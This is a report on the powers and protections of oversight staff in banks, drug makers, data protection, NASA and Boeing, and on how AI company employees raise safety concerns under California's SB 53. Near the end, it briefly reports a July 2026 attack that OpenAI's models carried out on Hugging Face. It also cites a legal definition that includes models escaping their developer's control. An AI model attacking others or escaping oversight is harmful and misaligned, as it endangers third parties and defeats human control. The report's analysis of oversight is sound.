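Board practices may matter more than which posts exist. *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies after regulators raised their standards, found a strong association between a bank's tail risk and its board's "risk appetite" practices, which concern how much risk the bank is willing to take. Individual failures are weak evidence of whether having a chief risk officer (CRO) makes a difference. JPMorgan Chase had both a CRO and a risk committee when its London office lost $6 billion in 2012, as Bank Director pointed out,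 but Silicon Valley Bank had no CRO for much of 2022, the year before it collapsed, according to Banking Dive.

### A safety title with no added authority

An AI company might appoint a head of safety but leave release decisions with the same executives. The Dodd-Frank study is the closest match to this case, and it gives no reason to expect the appointment alone to make the company's products safer. If Pernell and colleagues are right about licensing, the appointment could even make the products less safe, because engineers who used to look for problems themselves might assume that the head of safety was doing it.

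The diversity results are more encouraging, but the diversity officers had advantages that a head of safety may lack. Their employers had to report the race and sex of their managers to the government every year, so an officer could show a department head that nothing had changed. Employers also knew they could be sued. Safety has no equally simple yearly count, so a company that wanted similar results would need another way to hold its managers accountable. It could also keep product managers responsible for the safety of their releases, much as diversity task forces kept line managers involved.

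The officer's title is weak evidence for someone judging the company from outside. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a CRO, including those that did badly in the crisis. An outsider would learn more from the officer's rank and pay, and from whether the board committee overseeing her work meets often and includes someone who knows the subject. Even these may partly reflect how cautious the company already was. Neither Ellul and Yerramilli's index nor the diversity survey recorded to whom the officer reported or whether she could stop anything, so they don't show how much difference those powers would make.

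## Powers and protections of oversight staff in drug making, data protection, spaceflight and aviation

In an American drug factory, quality staff can refuse to release a batch of medicine that the company wants to sell. The law gives them *stop authority*, the formal power to halt a product, process or release until a condition is met. Many oversight staff have less power. A European data protection officer can only advise, although her employer may not fire her for it. In 2003, NASA's safety staff depended on the programs they checked for funding.

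Most of the evidence on how much these powers matter comes from regulations, court cases and investigations of failures. It shows fairly well how a particular arrangement failed, but not how often similar ones work, because there is usually no public report when a bad batch is stopped before it leaves the factory.

### How a quality unit stops a batch

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit (21 CFR 211.22, eCFR, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*). The unit has "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. It can review production records, must have access to adequate laboratories, and approves or rejects any procedure that affects a drug's quality.

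Suppose a company makes cough syrup with propylene glycol, an ingredient that sometimes contains a lethal contaminant. The regulation on testing and approval or rejection of components bars workers from using a shipment until the quality control unit has released it. During production, the unit must approve or reject the half-made syrup, for instance at the end of an important stage (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The regulation on testing and release for distribution then requires laboratory tests of the finished batch. Before the company ships any of it, eCFR's *Production record review* also requires the unit to check the records to confirm that workers followed the written procedures.

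If the syrup fails a test, the company must reject it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2019). Production managers who want to rework the batch and sell it need the quality unit's approval for that too, under eCFR's *Reprocessing*. The company must also investigate the failure and check other batches that may share the fault, including any it has already sold.

A manager who ships the syrup anyway puts the company in legal trouble. Breaking these rules makes a drug legally "adulterated", whatever is in the bottle, and the eCFR makes both the drug and the person responsible subject to regulatory action. The quality unit can therefore point to a legal risk that doesn't depend on its own standing in the company.

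When the FDA wrote the rule, some companies objected that it interfered with management's right to organize the business. One comment objected that the rule still let a company put the quality unit under the production department. The FDA replied in 1978 that the unit must have "final responsibility for certain actions in the manufacturing process" but that managers could otherwise organize the firm as they liked. In a very small firm, one person could serve as the unit.

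FDA's later guidance, *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006), goes somewhat further. The agency normally expects quality staff to be independent of manufacturing. Where one person must do both jobs, it recommends that someone else periodically review the quality work. But guidance does not bind companies, and the law that specifies who decides about a batch largely does not specify who sets that person's pay.

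### How managers got around a quality unit

In *Wittman Pharma, Inc* (2024), a warning letter to a Florida maker of cough, cold and allergy medicines, the FDA describes how senior managers bypassed the quality unit. While the company was investigating why some tablets had become discolored, managers reclassified the problem from "moderate" to "minor", a level that did not require an investigation under the company's own procedures. The company disposed of the tablets and closed the case without finding a cause. The FDA concluded that the quality unit lacked adequate authority.

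The managers changed the category that would have triggered the unit's work, so they did not have to overturn a rejection or argue with anyone about the tablets. Stop authority is therefore much weaker if somebody else decides what counts as a problem.

The unit had also failed to use the power it had. The company shipped part of another batch on July 19, 2023, took samples to test it for microbes on August 10, and got the unit's approval on August 23, five weeks after the shipment. Anyone in the unit who had objected in July would have had legal support, but FDA inspectors did not arrive until the following February.

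Rejected products can also reach customers even when nobody overrules the rejection. FDA's *Wisconsin Pharmacal Company, LLC* (2025) describes a quality unit that rejected a spray filled from one vessel because it failed a test. About half of the rejected product went to customers anyway. The company blamed its scanning procedure and retrained its staff. The FDA found this response inadequate and asked for a plan to give the unit enough authority and resources.

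Warning letters cover only companies inspectors caught, so they cannot show how common such cases are. The FDA Group, a consultancy, reports that operations staff or commercial pressure often override quality units, formally or informally. It sells audits to drug companies, so it probably sees more factories with problems than without, but it also sees informal pressure that would never appear in a batch record.

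### A data protection officer who can only advise

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies whose main business involves certain large-scale uses of personal data, to appoint a data protection officer. She checks whether her employer follows the law. Article 38, *Position of the data protection officer*, protects her in more ways than the drug rule protects a quality unit:

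- The employer must involve her early in every issue that concerns personal data.
- It must give her the resources she needs, and access to the data and to the operations that use it.
- Nobody may instruct her on how to do these tasks.
- The employer may not dismiss or penalize her for doing them.
- She reports directly to the highest level of management.

Yet the data protection officer monitors and advises but has no power to give orders, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*. A company that fails to involve her properly can be fined up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to Helbing's *Position of the Data Protection Officer*. The company therefore has to ask for her advice but can usually reject it, at the risk that a regulator or court will later agree with her.

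Helbing suggests a compromise in which staff bring any new use of data to the officer and wait out a set review period before starting it. The officer would be able to delay a project but not veto it. A delay can help a good deal if the project is still a plan, but very little if the product already has a launch date and customers waiting.

### When an employer can dismiss the officer

An employer that wants to get rid of an inconvenient officer will rarely give her advice as the reason. The Court of Justice of the European Union in effect considered this problem in *Leistritz* (2022). Leistritz, a German company, had appointed its head of legal affairs as data protection officer in February 2018. In July it gave the officer notice, saying that it was reorganizing and would outsource both functions. If a company is required to have a data protection officer, German law allows it to dismiss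 that officer only for "just cause", meaning a serious reason, and the lower German courts held that this reorganization was not one.

Germany's Federal Labor Court asked the EU court whether EU law permits such strong protection, and the EU court said it does. Article 38 itself forbids only dismissing officers for performing their tasks, but a country may go further as long as it does not force employers to keep an officer who lacks the qualifications or does the job badly. If only Article 38 applied, an officer who lost her job in a reorganization would have to argue that the reorganization was a pretext. The German rule requires the employer to have a serious reason, whatever its motive.

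*X-FAB Dresden* (2023) concerned a data protection officer who also chaired the company's works council, which represents employees. The company removed the officer at the request of a state data protection authority, which thought the two roles conflicted. The EU court repeated its view on dismissal and then interpreted Article 38's rule against conflicts of interest. A conflict exists if the officer's other job involves deciding why and how the organization processes personal data, because the officer would then be checking their own decisions. The court left the facts to the German judges, and in June 2023 the Federal Labor Court held that a works council chair typically cannot serve as data protection officer.

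An employer could misuse this rule by giving an officer other duties and then declaring a conflict of interest. But without the rule, a company could appoint its head of marketing and claim to have an independent officer, and companies are probably tempted to do this more often.

An officer who challenges a dismissal in court may spend years away from the work, even if they eventually win, because cases are slow and judges disagree. The University of Liechtenstein's *Written Observations* (2025) to the EFTA Court, which hears cases from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, describe a dispute over Liechtenstein's dismissal rules for officers in public bodies. The Supreme Court had ruled on it, but the State Court set the ruling aside as arbitrary and the case had to start again.

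### What regulators found about these officers

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities across Europe sent questionnaires to organizations and their data protection officers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, published the results in January 2024, based on more than 17,000 replies. Most officers reported that they had the skills they needed and did not receive instructions on how to do their work. But the authorities also found that some organizations had not appointed an officer when they had to, and that some officers had too little time or money, had conflicts of interest, or did not report to top management.

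The replies probably understate the problems, because the respondents were answering authorities that can fine them, and organizations that ignore the law were less likely to reply. The reported problems were still common enough for the board to recommend more guidance and enforcement.

In 2022 Berlin's data protection authority announced a €525,000 fine against a retail group's subsidiary because the subsidiary's data protection officer was supervising companies he ran. He was also managing director of two group companies that processed data on the subsidiary's behalf. The authority had warned the subsidiary the year before.

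### Columbia and the price of depending on a program

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers did not pursue the request. On February 1 the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board treated NASA's organization as a cause of the accident along with the foam. Safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam strike, but the board found them passive. They did not pass on the engineers' doubts or question the managers' conclusion that the strike did not endanger the flight.

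The board traced this partly to money and authority. Shuttle managers paid for much of the safety work on their own program and could decide how much to buy. NASA's head of safety in Washington set policy but did not command the safety staff at the space centers. The program also controlled its own technical requirements and could waive them. By design, the fuel tank was not supposed to shed foam that could damage the shuttle. But foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions for which the board had pictures, and the program had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

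The board recommended an independent technical authority to take over those requirements. Only this authority could grant waivers, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted headquarters to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, with a separate budget.

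At both NASA and Wittman Pharma, the people responsible for flights or production had the power to decide what counted as an anomaly, and they used it to make a problem look routine.

In 2003, NASA set up a centrally funded engineering and safety center to examine problems independently of the programs. In early 2005, NASA gave its chief engineer authority over technical requirements, which he exercised through designated experts. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon replaced this system with one that ran through the space centers' engineering departments. NASA kept the principle that technical authority should be separate from the program managers, though not quite in the form the board had described.

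A serious disagreement arose under the new arrangement in June 2006. The shuttle's tank had shed foam again on a flight the year before, and engineers still worried about one part of it. At the final review, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded that the shuttle was not ready to fly. Griffin overruled them. They accepted the decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

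Shuttles had lost foam and still landed safely many times before Columbia, so the safe landing does not prove that Griffin was right. But the process had clearly improved. Two senior people objected on the record, gave reasons and kept their careers, and the administrator had to take public responsibility for going ahead. The two still lacked a quality unit's stop authority, and it is hard to say whether they would have had it if their objection had concerned the crew's survival.

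### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorizes manufacturers to do some of the checking. At Boeing, employees called *unit members* formally represent the FAA when they decide whether designs and aircraft meet its standards. Like a quality unit, they can withhold approval. But Boeing pays both them and the colleagues whose work they check.

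In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House Transportation Committee later published, 39 percent of respondents in such roles had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed a law in 2020 that restricted interference with unit members and required an expert panel to examine safety culture at manufacturers with this authority.

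The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024, after reviewing more than 4,000 pages of company documents and holding more than 250 interviews. By then, Boeing had changed its reporting lines so that unit members answered to different managers. The panel thought this had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but not removed them. Managers could still affect unit members' salaries and the order in which Boeing would furlough them. The panel also found that employees hesitated to report safety concerns because they feared retaliation, and that senior management and the rest of the company saw Boeing's safety culture differently.

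These findings are about managers' opportunities to punish unit members and the members' fear of punishment. The panel was not set up to find out how often managers had punished a unit member, and interviews would be a poor way to count it. But a unit member who believes she will be denied a raise if she refuses to sign may sign without anybody threatening her.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for a series of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the certification unit had pressed a member of the unit, who had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply, to approve the aircraft so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. If the allegation is correct, such pressure continued for years after Congress had acted against it. The FAA did learn of this case, which suggests that outside backing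 can do some good, though a fine of this size would have little lasting effect on a company as large as Boeing.

The FAA has a stronger sanction, which is to take back the authority it delegated. After the crashes, it stopped allowing Boeing to issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft and had its own inspectors issue them. It let Boeing resume part of this work in the same month that it proposed the fines. Taking back the authority protects unit members from pressure over those certificates, but it uses FAA inspectors, and the FAA delegated the work because it is short of them.

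### What prosecutors ask about compliance staff

The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (September 2024 edition) gives a more general list of what a working oversight function needs. Prosecutors use it when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. They ask whether the compliance program is well designed, has enough resources and power, and works in practice.

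Prosecutors ask how compliance staff compare with other departments in rank, pay and access to decision makers. They ask whether the company has turned down requests for resources and why, and whether compliance staff can get the data they need. The 2024 edition added a comparison between the technology a company uses to make money and the technology it gives to compliance. Prosecutors also ask whether compliance staff report directly to the board, and whether senior managers sit in when they meet with it.

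Prosecutors ask for specific deals that the company stopped or changed because of compliance concerns, a question that is particularly hard to answer with an organization chart. If a company has an impressive compliance department but no such deals, its salespeople may be unusually careful, but it is more likely that nobody listens to the department.

The document is not a law, and prosecutors normally ask these questions after something has gone wrong. They may never hear about a company that silences its compliance staff and avoids a scandal. Lawyers also know the questions in advance, so a company can set up whatever the document mentions without intending to use it. Edelman's work on antidiscrimination offices describes a similar outcome.

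### Seven features that give an oversight function leverage

These cases suggest seven features that help oversight staff change a decision. Nobody has tested them separately, and some have much better support than others. The authority to stop work and the presence of an outside body most clearly limit what a manager can get away with. Several of the other features mainly affect whether the officer dares to use her authority and knows when to use it.

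- **Clear mandate.** The drug rule names the things that the quality unit approves or rejects, so nobody has to debate whether a batch is its business. Managers can hollow out the mandate by reclassifying a problem, as they did at Wittman Pharma. The Columbia board's answer was to let the independent authority do the classifying.

- **Access to information.** Article 38 of the GDPR requires early involvement and access to the operations themselves. A company can satisfy this on paper by telling the officer about a project in the week before launch. It can also give her more than she can read. The FDA Group describes factories where the number of batch records makes a meaningful review impossible.

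- **Stop authority.** The quality unit's power to reject a batch is the best example, because the law forbids the company to sell the batch without its approval. The power means little if the product leaves before the decision, or if the warehouse ships what the unit has rejected. An officer who has never refused anything may also find it very hard to start with an important customer's order.

- **Reporting line.** The panel's finding that Boeing reduced the opportunities for interference when it moved unit members away from their old managers supports a separate line. So does NASA's experience before Columbia. But a line on a chart does not help if the old managers still influence raises, or if the officer sees the board only with the chief executive in the room.

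- **Protection from dismissal.** *Leistritz* shows how a legal rule can close off the obvious pretext, a reorganization. It does not prevent cheaper forms of punishment. An employer can leave the officer in her post while it freezes her pay, moves her staff elsewhere and stops inviting her to meetings. Article 38 forbids penalties as well as dismissal, but she would have to show that each of these was one.

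- **Budget.** The Columbia board wanted safety money to come from headquarters because a program that pays for its own checking can buy less of it. A separate budget can still be too small, and the European survey found officers without enough time or resources. Cutting a budget also attracts less attention than firing someone, and a company can usually give a business reason for it.

- **An outside body that backs the officer.** The FDA can go to court over a drug that a company made in breach of the rules, and the FAA can take back the authority it delegated. This gives a manager a reason to listen even if he thinks the officer is wrong. The backing weakens when inspectors come rarely, when fines are small next to the cost of a delay, or when the regulator depends on the company for most of what it knows. An officer also needs a safe way to reach the outside body, because it cannot support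 an objection that it never hears about.

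## How employees raise safety concerns with leadership, and what happens to them

Unlike a drug company's quality unit, most employees who think a decision is unsafe have no power to stop it and can only try to persuade someone who does. Researchers use the term *employee voice* for speaking up at work with concerns or suggestions, usually to someone with more power. *Issue selling* is a narrower term for getting top managers to pay attention to an issue and act on it.

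### How managers sell an issue to their superiors

In a theoretical 1993 paper, Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford developed the idea of issue selling, which is how employees try to get top managers to pay attention to a problem. Top managers have time for only a few of their organization's problems, so they may never look at an important one. How an employee raises it affects whether they do. She can describe faulty equipment as a danger to staff or as a future lawsuit, and can tie it to something the managers already worry about. She can raise it alone or with allies, in a written proposal or over coffee, in a meeting or in private. Dutton and Ashford predicted which choices would work but did not test those predictions in the paper.

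Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues later asked 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital about their attempts to raise issues with leadership, and collected 82 accounts of successes and failures. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*, the managers described making a business case, connecting their issue to other goals, involving peers and superiors, and using formal channels. They also studied the subject before raising it and thought about when to persist.

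These accounts are better evidence of what managers believe works than of what actually works. A manager whose proposal succeeded may credit her careful preparation even if her superiors already wanted the change. The accounts also rely on memory and come from a single hospital.

Managers also judge whether raising an issue is worth trying. The middle managers questioned in *Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997) most often said that a good setting for raising an issue has top managers who are willing to listen and a supportive culture. Executives who seem unwilling to listen will therefore hear fewer concerns, and may conclude that employees have few.

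The University of Michigan's *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss* gives later advice from Ashford and James Detert, which includes controlling anger, using the kind of data leaders prefer, and suggesting a specific fix. Ashford says managers who use these tactics succeed more often than those who don't. Some of this difference may be due to which managers use the tactics, since well-connected managers can more easily gather allies and know what data the boss likes.

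The evidence is better on whether employees should speak up in public or in private. In a 2021 paper, Sofya Isaakyan and colleagues found that managers were less willing to endorse an idea when an employee raised it in front of others, because this threatened the managers' image. The effect was weaker when the manager and employee had a good relationship.

Employees can also get better at selling issues to leadership. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* follows staff at a high-tech manufacturer who spent six years trying to get environmental concerns into the design of new manufacturing processes. Their methods changed considerably as they learned from earlier attempts and built up assets they could draw on. A safety researcher at an AI company may not have that long, particularly if she changes employers often.

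### Committed to the employer and to a cause

In a 1995 paper, Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully described a kind of issue seller they called the *tempered radical*, someone committed both to their organization and to a cause or community at odds with its dominant culture. One example is a feminist executive in a company run by and for men. An AI safety researcher who thinks her employer's technology could kill people, but wants careful people to build it, fits the description closely.

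A tempered radical knows how the organization works and can still see what is wrong with it. But colleagues may doubt her loyalty, and friends in the movement may think she has sold out. Meyerson and Scully also warn of gradual co-optation. She may decide to keep quiet until she is senior enough to be heard, and by then the years of silence may have changed her views.

They recommend *small wins*, limited changes that people can achieve without a confrontation and then build on. A safety researcher, for example, might secure a rule that her team sees every new model two weeks before launch. Small wins are less useful if she objects to building such models at all. The paper draws on the experience of people who stayed inside organizations and does not compare them with people who left, so it cannot show which group achieved more.

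### Why people keep quiet

In a 2000 paper, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken traced widespread silence among employees to managers' fear of negative feedback and to beliefs managers rarely state. Managers may assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers who hold these beliefs make decisions centrally and create few ways for staff to object. Employees conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

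That paper was also theoretical, but Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin followed it in 2003 with interviews of 40 employees. 85 percent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared being seen as troublemakers. The sample was small, and one occasion in a whole career was enough to be counted, so the figure does not show how often employees hold back.

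Employees may also keep quiet around a boss who has done nothing to discourage them. In four studies published in 2011, Detert and Amy Edmondson identified five unspoken rules that people carry from job to job:

- The boss probably feels personally attached to the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it badly.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
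- You should not embarrass your boss in public.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

People who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent, even after the researchers accounted for other influences on silence. So a company that replaces a harsh manager with a friendly one may not hear much more from the staff, at least at first.

The beliefs are partly correct. In a 2012 paper, Ethan Burris distinguished challenging voice, which questions how the organization does things, from supportive voice, which defends or builds on it. In one field study and two experiments, managers saw employees who challenged as more threatening and less loyal, rated their performance lower, and were less likely to endorse their ideas. The experiments help rule out the possibility that managers in the field study were reacting to employees who were difficult in other ways.

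A 2017 meta-analysis by Melissa Chamberlin, Daniel Newton and Jeffery LePine found that employees who suggested improvements tended to have better performance ratings, while those who warned about harmful practices tended to have worse ones. Safety staff spend much of their time giving warnings, so an ordinary performance review may penalize them for doing their job.

A company that never punishes critics may still hear few concerns if it never acts on them. In a 2021 paper, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan found that speaking up and staying silent are distinct behaviors. How safe employees felt was more closely related to whether they withheld concerns, while their belief that they could make a difference was more closely related to how much they spoke up.

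### Three ways to object to a launch

Suppose an AI company's safety framework requires outside biologists to test whether each new model can help people make weapons before the company releases it. The biologists tested a version in March. The company then trained the model further and now plans to release the stronger version in ten days, based on the March results. A researcher on the testing team believes this breaks the framework. Her manager thinks the two versions are similar enough for the March results to apply.

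She could make a business case by telling the head of product that retesting would take five days, whereas discovering the problem after launch could mean withdrawing the model and losing customers. Dutton and Ashford's hospital managers described using this kind of argument, and an executive can accept it without admitting that anybody did something wrong. But he can also do the calculation himself and reject the argument. If a competitor plans to launch in the same week, five days may look more expensive than a small chance of a disaster. Once she has argued about cost, she will find it harder to insist that the company had to run the test whatever it cost.

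She could instead present the launch as a rule violation. She would quote the sentence in the framework, show that the tested model is not the one being launched, and ask who approved the exception. She doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, which she probably can't do without the test. Her request also forces someone to decide and be named as the person who did. But her colleagues may hear an accusation, and Burris's results suggest that her manager may think less of her for it. The executives can also decide that the new version is not a "new model". Managers at Wittman Pharma did much the same when they reclassified discolored tablets as a minor problem.

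Or she could say that it is wrong to expose the public to a risk that nobody has measured. This appeal may move colleagues who don't care about the wording of the framework, and it is harder to rebut with a revenue forecast. David Mayer, Madeline Ong, Scott Sonenshein and Ashford found in 2019 that moral language could be more effective for social issues when the person raising the issue tied it to the organization's own values or mission, though people often avoid moral arguments at work because they expect bosses to dismiss them. Staff at AI companies that advertise their commitment to safety are well placed to make this connection. But colleagues who favor the launch may think she is calling them bad people, and she may find it difficult to accept a compromise later.

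With ten days left, her strongest argument is probably the rule. She could propose the five-day retest as the solution and cite the mission as the reason the rule exists. She could tell her manager privately first, then find a member of the launch team who shares her concern, much as Advent's interns needed a willing night resident. If her manager refuses, she can ask for the decision in writing and take it to whoever has authority over exceptions.

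Some of the standard advice works against an employee who raises a safety concern about missing data before a launch. Waiting for the right moment makes sense for a budget proposal, but she has to speak up before the launch happens. She is also tacitly expected to bring solid data, which she can't do when her complaint is that the data is missing.

### Two open letters from AI staff

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who reported a dangerous but legal practice could therefore have no protection.

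The letter asked AI companies to stop using agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risks, and to create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed. The companies did not adopt the four demands as a package. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October, but it was also under pressure over its exit agreements by then, so the letter was at most part of the reason.

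The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 was different because the employers endorsed it. Endorsement makes signing much safer and turns a challenge to the company into something closer to supportive voice, which managers in Burris's studies welcomed. The letter is therefore weak evidence that staff can safely oppose a decision their own company wants to make. A company that endorses a statement about the pace of development has also made a written commitment, which someone inside still has to invoke when a launch date is at stake.

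### Three resignations in 2026

Employees who resign in public no longer have to worry about what a manager will think, but they lose their job and any further influence inside the company.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter saying that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not identify a decision that Anthropic should reverse. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week over the company's plan to sell advertising in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she wrote that she feared the plan would give OpenAI a reason to manipulate people using what they had confided to the chatbot, and she proposed alternatives. Her essay was much closer than Sharma's letter to what the issue-selling research recommends, but OpenAI had already started testing the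 advertisements. Neither company is known to have reversed a decision because of these departures.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September attracted far more attention. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development.

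Coxon had spent less time at Anthropic than some coverage suggested. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) refers to three years at the lab, but that included his time at OpenAI. He told Axios, in an interview relayed in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners in its oversight. He may well be right, but this is a prediction about an industry, so a complaints office that investigates particular breaches would have had little to investigate.

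He left before any of his shares vested, so it is hard to argue that he was praising the company for money. An employee who had accumulated shares for years would have had more to lose by speaking, and might also have seen more.

Two Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. His reply is a good example of tempered radicalism because he seriously criticized his employer in public and kept working on the problem there. His seniority may have helped. A junior employee could not safely assume the same treatment, and OpenAI dismissed three researchers the following month.

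### What California's SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, partly addresses the "Right to Warn" letter. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model or have started a training run of that size. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are *large frontier developers* and have extra duties, including publishing and following a safety framework.

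That last duty matters considerably to the researcher with the outdated test, because without it her company's framework would be only a voluntary commitment. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, and California already protected employees who report lawbreaking. The company can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish a justification for any material change.

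LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects every employee who reports a violation. *Covered employees*, whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report some dangers that break no law.

| | Any employee | Covered employee |
|---|---|---|
| What she can report | A violation of the law, including SB 53 | The same, plus a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk |
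| To whom | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with such authority |
| Anonymous process inside a large developer | Probably, for violations | Yes |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists.

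The statute, as published on FindLaw, requires a large developer to give anyone who reports a concern anonymously a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done. The developer must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report. This addresses a weakness of ordinary complaints, which a middle manager can accept and then forget.

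The researcher does not have to go to the government first, because telling her own manager about the violation counts as a protected disclosure. But an email about lost customers might not count as reporting a violation or a danger, whereas one that cites the framework probably would. If she follows the issue-selling advice to make a business case, she could therefore lose some legal protection unless she also mentions the rule.

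If the company fires a covered employee, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider how the firing could discourage her colleagues from reporting concerns. She can recover her legal fees if she wins.

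### Who and what the law leaves out

The protections exclude contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack a model and look for weaknesses. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an amendment to the bill removed them from its coverage. The outside biologists in the example would have less protection than the researcher who read their results, unless a court treated the biologists as employees.

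It is also unclear how many employees count as "covered." LawAI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people directly responsible for catastrophic risks. A critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* complains that legislators "winnowed" the protections down to certain people and threats. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he might not have qualified. Posting on X is also not one of the listed channels, so SB 53 leaves out the "Right to Warn" letter's last demand, protection for employees who go public when everything else has failed.

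LawAI points out that the internal process is open to anyone with a good-faith concern, but the ban on retaliation protects only employees with reasonable cause for theirs. An employee who reports a vague worry may therefore have no claim if their name leaks and the company retaliates. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is very little for a company with $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee is a stronger deterrent because it could lead to damages and expose internal documents in open court.

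LawAI also doubts that the authorities could do much with a report of a danger that breaks no law, since the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene. But general laws may give him more room to act than SB 53 does. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over an attack that its models carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The state did not need a whistleblower to learn of the attack, because OpenAI had already disclosed it, but an employee's warning before July would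 have been much more useful than a report afterwards.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether employees have used SB 53. An anonymous report would leave no public trace, whether the company responded by running a missing test or ignored the report. From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed, but it will not include complaints that stayed inside the companies.

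Independent reviewers have had little to examine so far. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI developers in the summer of 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53's whistleblower section requires companies to tell staff their rights, but not to disclose publicly how the internal process works. A reviewer would need to know who reads the reports, how many led to a change, and whether the employees who filed them still work at the company.

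## Responsible-AI staff in technology companies: their working conditions

Technology companies hired people to apply written AI principles several years before AI developers published safety frameworks. These *responsible-AI staff* look for harms such as bias or misuse in their company's products and try to get product teams to fix them. They rarely have the power to stop a launch, so much of their job is persuading busy colleagues.

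### Four studies of people who raised concerns

Companies created many of these jobs after scandals such as the one over Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US election. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees, most of whom led teams. The paper calls them *ethics owners*, because in corporate jargon someone who "owns" a project is responsible for it across the company. Nearly all said outside pressure was a main reason their job existed. They also had trouble working out where in the company their job belonged, since the legal, policy, safety and product departments all did similar work.

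Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Fourteen of them worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release.

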